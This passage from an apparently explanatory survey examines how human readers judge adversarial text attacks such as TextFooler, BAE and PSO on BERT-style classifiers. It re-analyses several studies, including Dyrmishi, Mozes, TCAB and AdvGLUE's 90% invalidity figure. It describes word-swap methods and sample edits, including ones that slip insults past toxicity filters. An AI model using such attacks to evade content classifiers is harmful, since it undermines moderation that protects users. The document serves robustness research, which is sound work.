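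It also assumes that people read edited texts as accurately as untouched ones, which is doubtful. Participants rated the clarity of the edited reviews at 2.60 out of 4 on average, against 3.44 for the originals. If the error rate on edited reviews were 20%, the estimate for all nine attacks would rise from 78% to 86%.

When a checker's two kinds of error are not equally common, a more general formula applies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output, though it goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence. If a checker accepts a share a of the valid texts and rejects a share b of the invalid ones, then

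p = (A + b − 1) / (a + b − 1),

where A is now the share of texts that the checker accepts. Setting a and b both to 1 − q gives the simpler formula again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a and b from a separate set of examples with human labels. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With readers who are wrong 40% of the time, for example, the denominator is 0.2, and every sampling error in A becomes five times as large.

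The error rates must also come from texts similar to those being counted. Cen and colleagues had two experts check their automatic procedure on 400 rewritten claims, drawn equally from every type of attack. The procedure accepted 52.5% of the claims, but the reported figures imply that only 45% were valid and that it accepted about 18% of the invalid ones. At that rate, it would have accepted about 53 of Mistral-7B's 294 successes with the detail-removing attack even if all of them were invalid, but it accepted only one. The procedure evidently makes far fewer mistakes on that attack than on the whole mixture, and applying the general formula to that attack with the average error rates would give a negative share of valid texts.

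### Some texts have no label to keep

All these formulas assume that an edited text has either kept its label or changed it, which leaves out ambiguous texts. Suppose that of 100 edited reviews, 60 clearly keep their label, 20 clearly reverse it, and 20 could be read either way. If readers must choose between "positive" and "negative", they will split roughly evenly on the last 20. The study will then report that about 70 reviews kept their label and 30 lost it, and both numbers will be about ten too high.

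Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only those two choices. Readers matched the original label on 55.4% of BAE's examples, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That could mean that the attack reversed nearly half of the reviews, or that it left most of them unclear. BAE's texts scored 2.64 out of 4 for clarity, slightly above the average for the nine attacks, so most of them were probably not gibberish, though a clear sentence can still be ambiguous in sentiment.

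A third answer, which avoids this problem, comes from *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a report on a competition in fooling misinformation detectors. People sorted 100 successful attacks from each of six teams into three groups: meaning preserved, meaning changed, and no sense. Two people judged each pair of original and altered texts, and a third settled disagreements. The examples came from a fact-checking task, where changing a name or a year counts as changing the meaning.

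*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry, an extended version of the BeamAttack attack. The attack fooled the competition's fact-checking models nearly every time. People judged that 7% of its sampled successes preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the changed meanings came from a masked language model's suggestions, a weakness already seen in BAE, and that much of the nonsense came from deleting words.

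The corrected success rate is about 7% if nonsense counts as failure. Leaving the nonsense out of the sample would raise the validity rate to 7 out of 70, or 10%. The choice barely affects the conclusion here, but it could with more borderline cases, so a study should report all three shares. The human judgements also changed the order of the teams. BeamAttack's entry came last for preserving meaning. A team that swapped letters for look-alike characters did well with human readers, despite coming last in the automatic ranking.

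### What the search never tried

Correcting a count afterwards can only remove successes, not add the valid ones that the attack would have found if it had kept searching. Most attacks, as Fazla and colleagues note, stop at the first changed prediction, as TextFooler does. If that change came from swapping "best" for "worst", a synonym elsewhere in the review might still have changed the victim model's prediction without changing the true label, but the attack stops before trying it. When a reader rejects the example, the review is counted as a failed attack.

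The corrected success rate is therefore a fair score for the attack as its designers ran it, but only a lower bound on how often valid edits of the same kind could fool the victim. In the example of the 1,000 reviews, valid edits can fool the victim on at least 36% of the texts it had classified correctly, so its accuracy under a more careful attack would be at most 57.6%. Both bounds assume that the readers judged validity correctly.

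Several experiments have found valid adversarial examples that earlier attacks missed. Herel and colleagues replaced the sentence encoder in TextFooler with one designed to detect opposites. On Yelp reviews, the raw success rate fell slightly, from 90.5% to 87.4%, but the real success rate rose from 7.2% to 36.7%. On Rotten Tomatoes, the real success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. The victim models were the same, so the lower figures had understated how easily valid edits could fool them.

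Zhou and colleagues moved their validity check into the search itself, so that the attack rejected invalid edits and kept searching. GPT-4 decided which successes were valid. Averaged over four attacks, the corrected success rate rose from 25.6% to 37.8% on one set of short film reviews and from 19.2% to 42.5% on another. The check had also been trained on GPT-4's ratings, so the corrected rates may be too high. The extra searching increased the time per successful example on the first set from about 3 seconds to 34.

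A stricter search can lower the corrected success rate. When Zhou and colleagues instead raised the threshold on the ordinary sentence encoder to 0.90, the corrected rate on the first set fell to 12.9%, because the encoder is a poor check and rejects valid edits along with bad ones.

Cen and colleagues tried to repair 40 rejected examples, all rewritten claims that had fooled a checking model only because the rewriting had changed their meaning. They had GPT-4.1 restore the original meaning with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the validity test, and nine still fooled the model. A simple correction would have counted all 40 as failures. Each claim got only one repair attempt, so more attempts might have recovered more than nine.

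## What have human readers found?

Readers gave TextFooler's examples their original label 86% of the time, but only 18% of its successes passed a test of whether they kept their meaning. Across the human studies, the share of attacked texts that readers accept ranges from about 1% to well over 90%. Some attacks are far more likely than others to produce text that no longer fits its original label, but much of the range comes from how researchers asked the question.

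### Nine attacks and 378 readers

For their survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 178 people through LinkedIn and university networks and 200 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They ran nine word-replacing attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sets of film and business reviews. The survey used 3,168 texts from the 25,283 successful attacks, each at most 50 words long.

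Each participant first saw ten texts one at a time, five attacked and five untouched, and marked each as positive or negative. Nobody saw two versions of the same text in this task. Participants later saw four other attacked texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") and 4 ("yes").

Overall, 71.86% of readers' answers on attacked texts matched the original label, compared with 88.78% on untouched texts. After correcting for reader error, the estimate is that about 78% of attacked texts kept their original label. The table applies the same correction to each attack.

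| Attack | Answers matching the original label | Estimated share that kept the label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 57% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 67% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 77% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% | 2.09 |
| Faster genetic attack (F-Alzantot) | 84.2% | 94% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 97% | 2.09 |
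| Improved Genetic Algorithm | 87.5% | 98% | 2.58 |

Each row is based on 88 to 233 answers, so the percentages in the second column are uncertain by five to seven points either way. The results for the last four attacks are too close to distinguish from each other or from those for untouched text. The results for the first five are clearly worse than for untouched text.

The order fits how the attacks choose replacement words. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack get replacements from a masked language model. PSO swaps words that share "sememes", or basic units of meaning, and in one example it changed "dissatisfied" to "dazzling". PWWS often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. TextFooler and the two genetic attacks require the old and new words to have similar vectors, and almost all of their examples kept the original label.

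TextFooler did much worse on meaning, scoring 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". The Kuleshov attack scored even lower, although readers recognised its labels nearly as often as those of untouched reviews. The same people answered both questions about texts from the same pool, so differences between readers or reviews can't explain the gap between the label and meaning results.

Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample evenly over edits of different sizes, up to 40% of the words, so it probably contains a larger share of heavy edits than the attacks normally produce. This may have lowered the meaning scores, but it probably changed the label results little, because the share of words replaced had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. Fluency in English had no measurable effect either. Native speakers gave the original label 70.7% of the time,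 and people with limited working English did so 72.4% of the time.

### Long reviews, and people as attackers

One bad replacement in a 50-word text can remove the only clear statement of opinion, while a longer review usually repeats its verdict. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks against RoBERTa on 170 film reviews from the IMDB dataset, whose reviews average about 230 words.

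Forty-three paid workers also attacked the same reviews by hand. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they saw the model's confidence after each change. They were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact.

Three or four readers from a separate group then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). An average above 3 counted as positive and one below 3 as negative.

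| Attacker | Raw success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Failed attempts that kept their sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one text) |
| Faster genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | No failures |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |

BAE kept the label in 82% of its successes in these longer texts, compared with an estimated 57% in the shorter ones. Multiplying TextFooler's raw success rate by its share of preserved labels gives a corrected success rate of 92%. In the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, which tested whether attacks preserved meaning, the corrected rate was 18%.

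The last column shows that, for every attacker with enough failures to compare, failed edits kept their true label more often than successful ones. This is what we would expect if changing the true label helps an edit change the model's prediction, which would explain why label changes are concentrated among an attack's successes.

In 42% of the workers' successful attacks, the review no longer had its original sentiment, a far higher share than for any of the programs. This is surprising, since the workers understood the reviews and had been told to preserve the meaning. A plausible reason is that the programs could choose only from lists of similar words, whereas the workers could use any word and keep toning down the praise until the model's prediction changed. The workers needed an average of only 10.9 queries per success, though, while some of the programs needed thousands.

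### Reviews fare worse than insults

The human audit of TCAB, the collection of 1.5 million automatic attacks, produced much lower figures for reviews. Asthana and colleagues sampled up to 30 successes for each combination of attack, victim model and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each text's sentiment or toxicity from 1 to 5.

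A text counted as having kept its label if the median of its five ratings was above 3 for a positive review or toxic comment, or below 3 for a negative review. By this rule, 67.6% of the 5,581 texts had kept their label.

| Dataset | Type of text | Labels kept | Approximate share of TCAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | Tweets, by sentiment | 48.3% | 37% |
| SST-2 | Sentences and phrases from film reviews | 50.7% | 30% |
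| IMDB | Full film reviews | 52.4% | 10% |
| Hatebase | Tweets, by toxicity | 80.7% | 2% |
| Wikipedia | Discussion-page comments, by toxicity | 81.2% | 3% |
| Civil Comments | Comments on news sites, by toxicity | 81.3% | 19% |

The overall figure describes the audited sample better than the full collection, because sentiment texts made up less than half of the sample but are about three quarters of TCAB. Weighting the six datasets by size gives an estimate of about 57% of labels preserved, which does not appear in the paper. Also weighting each attack within each dataset raises the estimate to about 60%.

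Repetition is one of several possible causes of the 30-point gap between reviews and insults. A Wikipedia comment in TCAB calls its target a moron and, in the next sentence, a fool with no brains. The attack TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon", which fooled the classifier, but the second sentence is still an insult. A review, by contrast, may depend on one word. When BAE changed "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" to "satisfied", little of the criticism was left.

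The choice of originals may also have inflated the abuse figures. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, since abusers want to get past a filter and have little reason to make harmless comments look toxic. Workers who tend to rate anything rude or garbled as toxic would therefore have raised the score. The two-class review sets included both positive and negative originals, so a tendency to rate texts as positive would raise the score on the positive ones and lower it on the negative ones.

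The treatment of neutral ratings is a third cause. A median of 3 counted as a lost label, except for tweets that were neutral to begin with. A positive review rated 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 therefore failed, although none of the workers rated it negative. If all five workers had clicked at random, a positive or negative text would have passed about 32% of the time. BAE's score of 31% on SST-2 could mean that it reversed many sentences, made them neutral, or left workers guessing.

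A control group of untouched texts would have helped separate these explanations, but the published audit has none. Attacks that only misspell words are a rough substitute, because a misspelled review normally keeps its sentiment. The substitute is imperfect, since a single wrong letter in one comment turned a slur into "regarded". The misspelling attack Pruthi kept only 57% of labels on Climate Change, 61% on SST-2 and 50% on IMDB. VIPER, which swaps letters for others that look similar, kept 35% on IMDB. Such attacks can make a review hard to read, but they can hardly have reversed the sentiment of half the reviews.

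The audit's sentiment figures are therefore probably too low. TextFooler kept 54%, 43% and 41% of labels on the same three datasets, which is 70% to 95% as many as the misspelling attack kept. This comparison is crude, but it brings TCAB's results much closer to those of the other studies.

TextFooler preserved the labels of 41% of IMDB reviews in TCAB, but 93% in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues. This difference is hard to explain. Both teams used the TextAttack version of the attack against RoBERTa, although TCAB's figure also includes attacks on two other models. TCAB's figure is based on about 45 reviews, so sampling error could account for about 14 percentage points of the 52-point gap.

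The scoring rules explain some of the difference. The ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 that failed TCAB's test average 3.6, so they would have passed the other test. TCAB's limit of 500 queries per text probably doesn't explain the difference, because an attack that has to stop early should make smaller edits. The result from Mozes and colleagues is more trustworthy, since they also tested their readers on the unedited reviews, and those ratings correlated strongly with the recorded labels (r = 0.89).

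### From single words to whole texts

The lowest estimates come from people who never saw a complete edited text. Hauser and colleagues took 100 replacements from each of four attacks on news items and Yelp reviews, and showed ten workers only the old and new words. For another 100 replacements per attack, five workers saw the word in an 11-word fragment. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, and a replacement passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

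| Attack | Passed as a word pair | Passed in a fragment | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% | About 1% |

PWWS did worse when workers could see the context, as expected of an attack that confuses the senses of a word. None of BAE's 100 word pairs passed.

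The fourth column applies the formula wⁱ, described above, to the third. The formula treats each replacement as independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but argue that their estimates are more likely to be too generous than too harsh. One reason they give is that a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept the whole text, even if they would have accepted each change alone.

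The error could also go the other way. Suppose an attack makes three replacements in every text, and all three are good in a quarter of the texts and bad in the rest. People would accept 25% of the replacements, and 25% of the texts would be valid, but the formula would estimate that fewer than 2% of the texts are valid. Real texts are less extreme, but some contain many words with close synonyms and others contain few, so good replacements probably cluster.

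Studies of whole texts partly test this extrapolation. Every edited text has at least one replacement, so the formula cannot give a validity rate above w, which is 24% for TextFooler. But when Herel and colleagues showed people complete pairs, TextFooler exceeded that limit on three of the four datasets. Only the Yelp reviews, at 8%, came near the extrapolated figure. The texts were different, and a question about similarity is easier to pass, but the extrapolation probably still underestimates validity for short texts. It also doesn't directly measure whether labels change. BAE is the worst of the shared attacks in both the extrapolation and the pilot study of meaning.

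Hauser and colleagues had trouble getting reliable answers even about single words. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they thought the question was whether both words would fit. The researchers added a note explaining the difference, using the example "Today was a (good/bad) day", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs.

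### What the designers of attacks reported

The people who invented these attacks usually reported much better results, but their studies were mostly small. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted two readers in the original TextFooler study, three each for BAE, BERT-Attack and PSO, and none for the Improved Genetic Algorithm or the faster genetic attack.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of 100 film reviews that the original genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM. The attack could change at most 20% of a review's words, and 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues later tested a faster version of the attack, for which the estimated share of preserved labels is 94% after correction for reader error. This supports the original finding that the attack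 usually preserves the label.

Alzantot and colleagues had weaker evidence that their edits preserved meaning. Volunteers compared each edited review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, slightly below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though the researchers describe the perceived difference as small.

In other studies, readers had an easier choice than the classifier. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attacked a classifier that predicts a Yelp review's rating on a five-class scale. Readers chose the right label for 95.6% of 50 untouched reviews and 93.9% of 50 attacked ones. However, they chose between only two labels, the true one and the attack's target, which was normally at the opposite end of the scale. If an edit turned a one-star complaint into a two-star complaint, the true label would change, but a reader offered only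 one star or five would still pick one star. The result shows that the attack seldom moves a review's true rating to the opposite end of the scale, but not how often it moves the rating by one class.

Voting can similarly hide ambiguity. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) had three workers mark each text as positive or negative in its human evaluation of PSO, and took the majority label. Three votes between two choices always produce a majority, so a text that could be read either way still received a label and had an even chance of counting as valid.

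In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020), five workers labelled each of 100 original and 100 attacked texts per dataset. News items had four possible topics, and a text without a majority counted as an error. Accuracy on news items fell from 90% for the originals to 81% for the attacked versions, while accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 90%. The attack had replaced about 15% of the words in the news items and about 3% in the reviews, so the amount of editing may explain part of the difference, along with the change of task.

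### Why the studies disagree about TextFooler

Xu and colleagues used automatic scores to compare six attacks, then had people judge the three best: TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. The victim model was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks. HotFlip and TYC use the model's inner workings. Workers read 50 successful examples from each attack and 50 unaltered reviews, and could answer "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". The table gives the results when the attacks were set to lower the model's accuracy from 97% to about 75%.

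| Text | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The third option makes these figures look worse than those from a forced choice. If the undecided answers had split evenly, untouched reviews would have scored about 90%, nearly the same as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Reviews altered by TextFooler would have scored 74%, 12 points lower than in that survey. With only 50 reviews, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

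Xu and colleagues conclude that all three attacks sacrifice the original sentiment to fool the classifier, and in a sense "cheat". The high shares of examples with the opposite sentiment support the charge of cheating. The evidence for a trade-off between preserving sentiment and fooling the classifier is weaker. At a gentler setting, HotFlip lowered the classifier's accuracy only to about 93%, yet just 44% of its examples kept their sentiment, fewer than at the stronger setting.

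The next table puts the results for TextFooler together.

| Study | What readers judged | How they saw the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment | Alone | 93% kept |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment | Alone | 85.9% matched |
| Asthana and colleagues | Toxicity | Alone | 74–82% kept |
| Xu and colleagues | Sentiment | Alone | 69% matched |
| Asthana and colleagues | Sentiment | Alone | 41–54% kept |
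| Xu and colleagues | Whether it was a good paraphrase | Beside the original | 74% good |
| Herel and colleagues | Whether the meaning was similar | Beside the original | 8–43% passed |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one replacement kept the meaning | Fragments, change highlighted | 24% passed |
| Zhou and colleagues | How similar the meaning was | Beside the original, changes marked | 18% passed |

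In most tests with human readers, TextFooler's changes preserve a text's label, but they fail most tests of whether the meaning stays the same. In one review, it changed a film's "social texture and realism" to "social textures and lifelike", and American teen comedies to "usa childish comedies". A reader can guess that the altered review is still meant as praise without agreeing that it says the same thing as the original.

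Each group has one clear exception. TCAB's sentiment figures are low for a test of label, probably because of the scoring. The 74% of good paraphrases is high for a test of meaning, possibly because of the attack's settings. Xu and colleagues limited TextFooler to between one and seven replacements, and the victim was still 74% accurate under attack. In most of the other studies, the attack could keep editing until it fooled the victim on nearly every text, including those that needed heavy changes.

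Showing readers the original next to the edited text can also shift their answers either way. When researchers highlight the changes, readers notice every flaw. When they don't, and the texts are long, readers may hardly notice the changes. Hauser and colleagues expect that people asked whether two long documents are similar will often say yes without checking.

Meng and Wattenhofer measured how imprecise readers' similarity ratings are by including pairs of identical texts, which should have scored 5 out of 5. Identical short news items scored 4.96, but identical film reviews, which are longer, scored only 4.13. Reviews changed by the attack scored 3.40 when compared with the originals. The difference between attacked and identical reviews was therefore 0.73 points, less than the 0.87 points that readers took off identical reviews.

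Taking a vote or an average across more readers can reduce this noise, provided that they make different mistakes. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, each answer counted separately, so individual mistakes directly affected the result. Combining answers can't correct a badly worded question or a misplaced threshold.

### A recent study of suspicion

Newer experiments often have human readers judge something other than the label. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences, on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05. Sentences altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.23, those by TextFooler 2.24, those by the misspelling attack Pruthi 2.55, and those by BAE 2.68.

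These ratings are a good measure of how much readers differ, though they don't show whether a label changed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. They disagreed least about unaltered sentences and most about those BAE had altered.

The share of attacked sentences that readers suspected also depends heavily on the cut-off. It was 27% if only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found 60% when they gave readers a plain choice between "written by a human" and "computer-altered".

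The two studies rank the attacks differently. Readers were more suspicious of TextFooler (61.5%) than of BAE (50.6%) in the earlier study, but more suspicious of BAE in the later one. Tonni and colleagues say they are not sure why.

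## Are nine in ten automatic attacks really invalid?

The most widely quoted estimate of how often automatic attacks produce bad text comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a human-checked benchmark built from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. According to its abstract, around 90% of the examples from most attacks either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. But automatic filters removed about four in five of the word-level examples for other reasons before any annotator saw them.

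### From attack to benchmark

The benchmark covers five tasks. The task in SST-2 is to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and in QQP it is to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. The other three are forms of entailment. MNLI has the usual three classes, RTE has two, entailment and everything else, and in QNLI the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

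Wang and colleagues made the automatic examples in four steps.

1. Attack. They attacked three "surrogate" models, which stood in for the models that the benchmark would later test. These were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Five attacks changed individual words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PSO, the misspelling attack TextBugger, and CompAttack, which combines several of these methods. Three others rewrote whole sentences.
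2. Transfer filter. An example made against one surrogate stayed in only if it also fooled the other two.
3. Edit filter. A word-level example dropped out if the attack had changed more than 15% of its words. For rewritten sentences, the researchers kept those with the highest BERTScore similarity to the original.
4. Human filter. Five paid workers labelled each remaining example. It entered the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label was the original one.

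The transfer filter makes sense for a benchmark, which should contain weaknesses that many models share. Wang and colleagues define a "curated" success rate, which counts only the successes that survive all the filters, and a filter rate, which is 1 − (curated rate / raw rate). On SST-2, TextFooler had a raw success rate of 95.4% and a curated rate of 9.0%, so its filter rate was 90.6%. No attack had a curated rate above 10.5% on any task. The well-known 90% figure is this filter rate, and the problem is that it counts rejections at every stage alike, including those by the transfer filter.

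### What the 90% contains

The paper's appendix breaks down the filter rate for the five word-level attacks. The table gives the average across these attacks for each task, as a percentage of all successful attacks. The last column is calculated from the others and covers only the examples that people read.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many edits | Readers disagreed | Readers agreed on another label | Kept | Rejected, of those read |
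|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 53% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 68% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 70% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 71% |

Out of 1,000 successful attacks on SST-2, 615 failed to fool the other models and 160 changed too many words. People read the remaining 225. They disagreed about 81 and agreed on a different label for 39, which left about 105 for the benchmark.

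People judged 12% of the successful attacks invalid or ambiguous and 10% valid, and nobody judged the other 78%. From these numbers alone, the share that is invalid or ambiguous could be anywhere from 12% to 90%. For MNLI, the range is 14% to 94%.

Wang and colleagues mention in their main text that low transferability and heavy editing removed around 60–80% of the examples, although their table puts it at 77–85%. But they write in the introduction that only around 10% of the generated examples won four of five votes for the original label, and a reader would naturally assume that annotators had voted on all of them. Elsewhere, they cite a validity of 65.5% from the study that introduced PSO as an example of how low validity can fall.

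Even among the examples that people read, 53% to 71% were rejected, which is a high rate. But most of these rejections occurred because readers disagreed about the label. Readers settled on a different label for about 18% of the SST-2 examples they read and 26% of the MNLI examples. The SST-2 figure is close to the estimate from Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey that about 22% of attacked reviews had lost their original label.

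The filter rate also hides large differences between attacks. These are the figures for SST-2.

| Attack | Filter rate | Share of successes that people read | Rejected, of those read |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 90.7% | 26.5% | 65% |
| TextFooler | 90.6% | 25.4% | 63% |
| TextBugger | 90.0% | 12.7% | 22% |
| BERT-Attack | 89.8% | 21.1% | 52% |
| CompAttack | 86.6% | 26.5% | 50% |

TextFooler and TextBugger have almost the same filter rate, but readers rejected nearly three times as many of TextFooler's examples. Readers agreed on a different label for 21% of TextFooler's examples and 4% of TextBugger's. We would expect TextBugger's share to be lower, since the words it misspells usually keep their meaning. TextBugger's filter rate is 90% largely because the edit filter removed 22% of its successes, more than for any other attack on this task.

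TextFooler did poorly even with strict settings. Wang and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.8 for sentiment, compared with TextAttack's default of 0.5, and readers saw only the lightly edited examples.

### What the automatic filters leave unknown

Neither automatic filter tests whether the label has changed. In the four-word review "the acting is amateurish", from the TCAB collection, misspelling the last word changes 25% of the words, so the edit filter would discard a valid example. Any single replacement in a sentence of six words or fewer exceeds the limit. In the longer review that accused a director of "little enthusiasm", changing "little" to "much" reverses the opinion but alters only one word in sixteen, or about 6%, so that example would pass.

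The transfer filter has a different flaw. It rejects an example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, although that example is still a valid attack on BERT. The filter may also increase the share of label-changing examples, because accurate models tend to agree when the true label changes but are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 successes change the true label and the other 800 preserve it. If the other two models both predict the new label on 80% of the label-changing examples, but both make the same mistake as the attacked model on only 30% of the label-preserving ones, 160 label-changing and 240 label-preserving examples pass. The filter keeps 40% of the examples, close to the 38% that passed on SST-2, but the label-changing share doubles from 20% to 40%. The probabilities are invented, so this shows only that the effect could be large.

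The edit filter may have the opposite effect because it removes heavily altered text. That effect could be weak, though, since the amount of editing made no measurable difference to the labels in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. So neither the 53% nor the 90% is a sound estimate for the discarded examples.

The corrected success rate depends heavily on the choice of filter. If readers had accepted TextFooler's discarded examples as often as the ones they read (37%), its corrected success rate on SST-2 would be about 35% instead of 9%. TextBugger's, also 9%, would be about 69%.

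### How often would untouched text fail?

The human filter is strict enough to reject some unaltered text as well. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 unaltered GLUE examples correctly. About 100 people tried each task, and 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI. Wang and colleagues then tested the qualified workers on another 100 unaltered examples. On average, a single worker gave the recorded label 89.2% of the time for SST-2 and 80.4% for MNLI.

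If each worker is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least four out of five are right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p).

For SST-2 this is 0.565 + 0.342 = 0.907, so about 9% of untouched sentences would fail. About 25% would fail for MNLI, and 14% or 15% for the other three tasks.

Workers' mistakes are not really independent, because some examples mislead many people at once. If they were, a majority vote of five workers would be right about 99% of the time on SST-2 and 95% on MNLI, but the reported accuracies are 95% and 85%. If difficulty varies between examples but workers still answer each one separately, the failure rate for untouched text could be from 8% to 18% on SST-2 and from 17% to 33% on MNLI.

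The independent figures allow a rough adjustment for strict voting. If edited texts that keep their label pass as often as untouched ones, and no other texts pass, the share of valid texts among the texts people read is 46.5% / 0.907, or 51%, for SST-2 and 29.3% / 0.745, or 39%, for MNLI. The share of label-changing or ambiguous texts then falls from 53% to 49% for SST-2 and from 71% to 61% for MNLI, so strict voting explains only a small part of the rejections.

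The agreement scores also suggest that the attacks did real damage to the text. Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of readers agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On SST-2 it was 0.74 for untouched text and 0.26 for the adversarial examples before the human filter. On MNLI the corresponding scores were 0.62 and 0.33.

After the filter, kappa rose to 0.67 on MNLI but only to 0.52 on SST-2, still well below the score for untouched sentences. A randomly chosen worker matched the majority label on 87% of the surviving SST-2 examples. Since a worker always matches a unanimous vote and matches a four-to-one vote 80% of the time, only about 35% of those examples could have been unanimous, and the rest had one dissenter.

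### What got into the benchmark

Of the test set's 4,978 items, 1,760 (35%) did not go through the filters. In 1,013 of these, a program had added a distraction, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other 747 came from people or from handwritten templates and include misleading sentences from the reading-comprehension attack by Jia and Liang.

Wang and colleagues exempted these items because their labels were valid by construction or had already been through crowdsourced annotation. This is reasonable for most of them, since a stray web address does not change what a review says. But because of the exemption, the AdvGLUE website overstates annotator agreement when it describes every example in the benchmark as "highly agreed".

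At least one label-changing example seems to have passed the filters, and it appears under QQP in the paper's own list of sample items. The original questions were "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" (MMA is mixed martial arts), and they were correctly labeled "not equivalent". A paraphrasing attack then changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions are now about the same age, so most readers would call them duplicates.

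The benchmark still records the pair as "not equivalent", so it marks a model wrong for answering "equivalent". All three surrogates gave that answer, so the pair passed the transfer filter. It is less clear why the pair passed the human filter. Perhaps the workers saw a difference between "you" and "I", or read the new question as a statement.

A second sample is more debatable. PSO changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers have influenced your life the most. The other question in the pair is still about influence, and the recorded label is still "equivalent". A reader who takes "infected" for a mistake would agree with that label, but one who reads it literally would not.

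Two samples are too few to show how common such errors are. The test set was secret until January 2024, when its creators released it with detailed annotations, so other researchers can now look for more errors.

### How later papers use the figure

You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, cite Wang and colleagues for the finding that 90% of automated attacks changed the meaning or confused annotators. They omit the automatic filters and the original abstract's qualifiers "most" and "around". They also add three examples of their own. In one, BAE reversed the meaning of "that's a bad sign" by changing it to "that's a good sign". In another, PWWS turned praise, "A refreshing Korean film", into nonsense, "axerophthol review Korean film". Axerophthol is an obscure name for vitamin A, so the attack apparently treated the article "A" as the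 vitamin. These examples show that bad edits exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are.

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, repeats the figure in nearly the same terms. It recommends filtering examples automatically before people score them, to reduce the annotation work. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but the overall rejection rate would again combine examples rejected by the filter with examples rejected by people.

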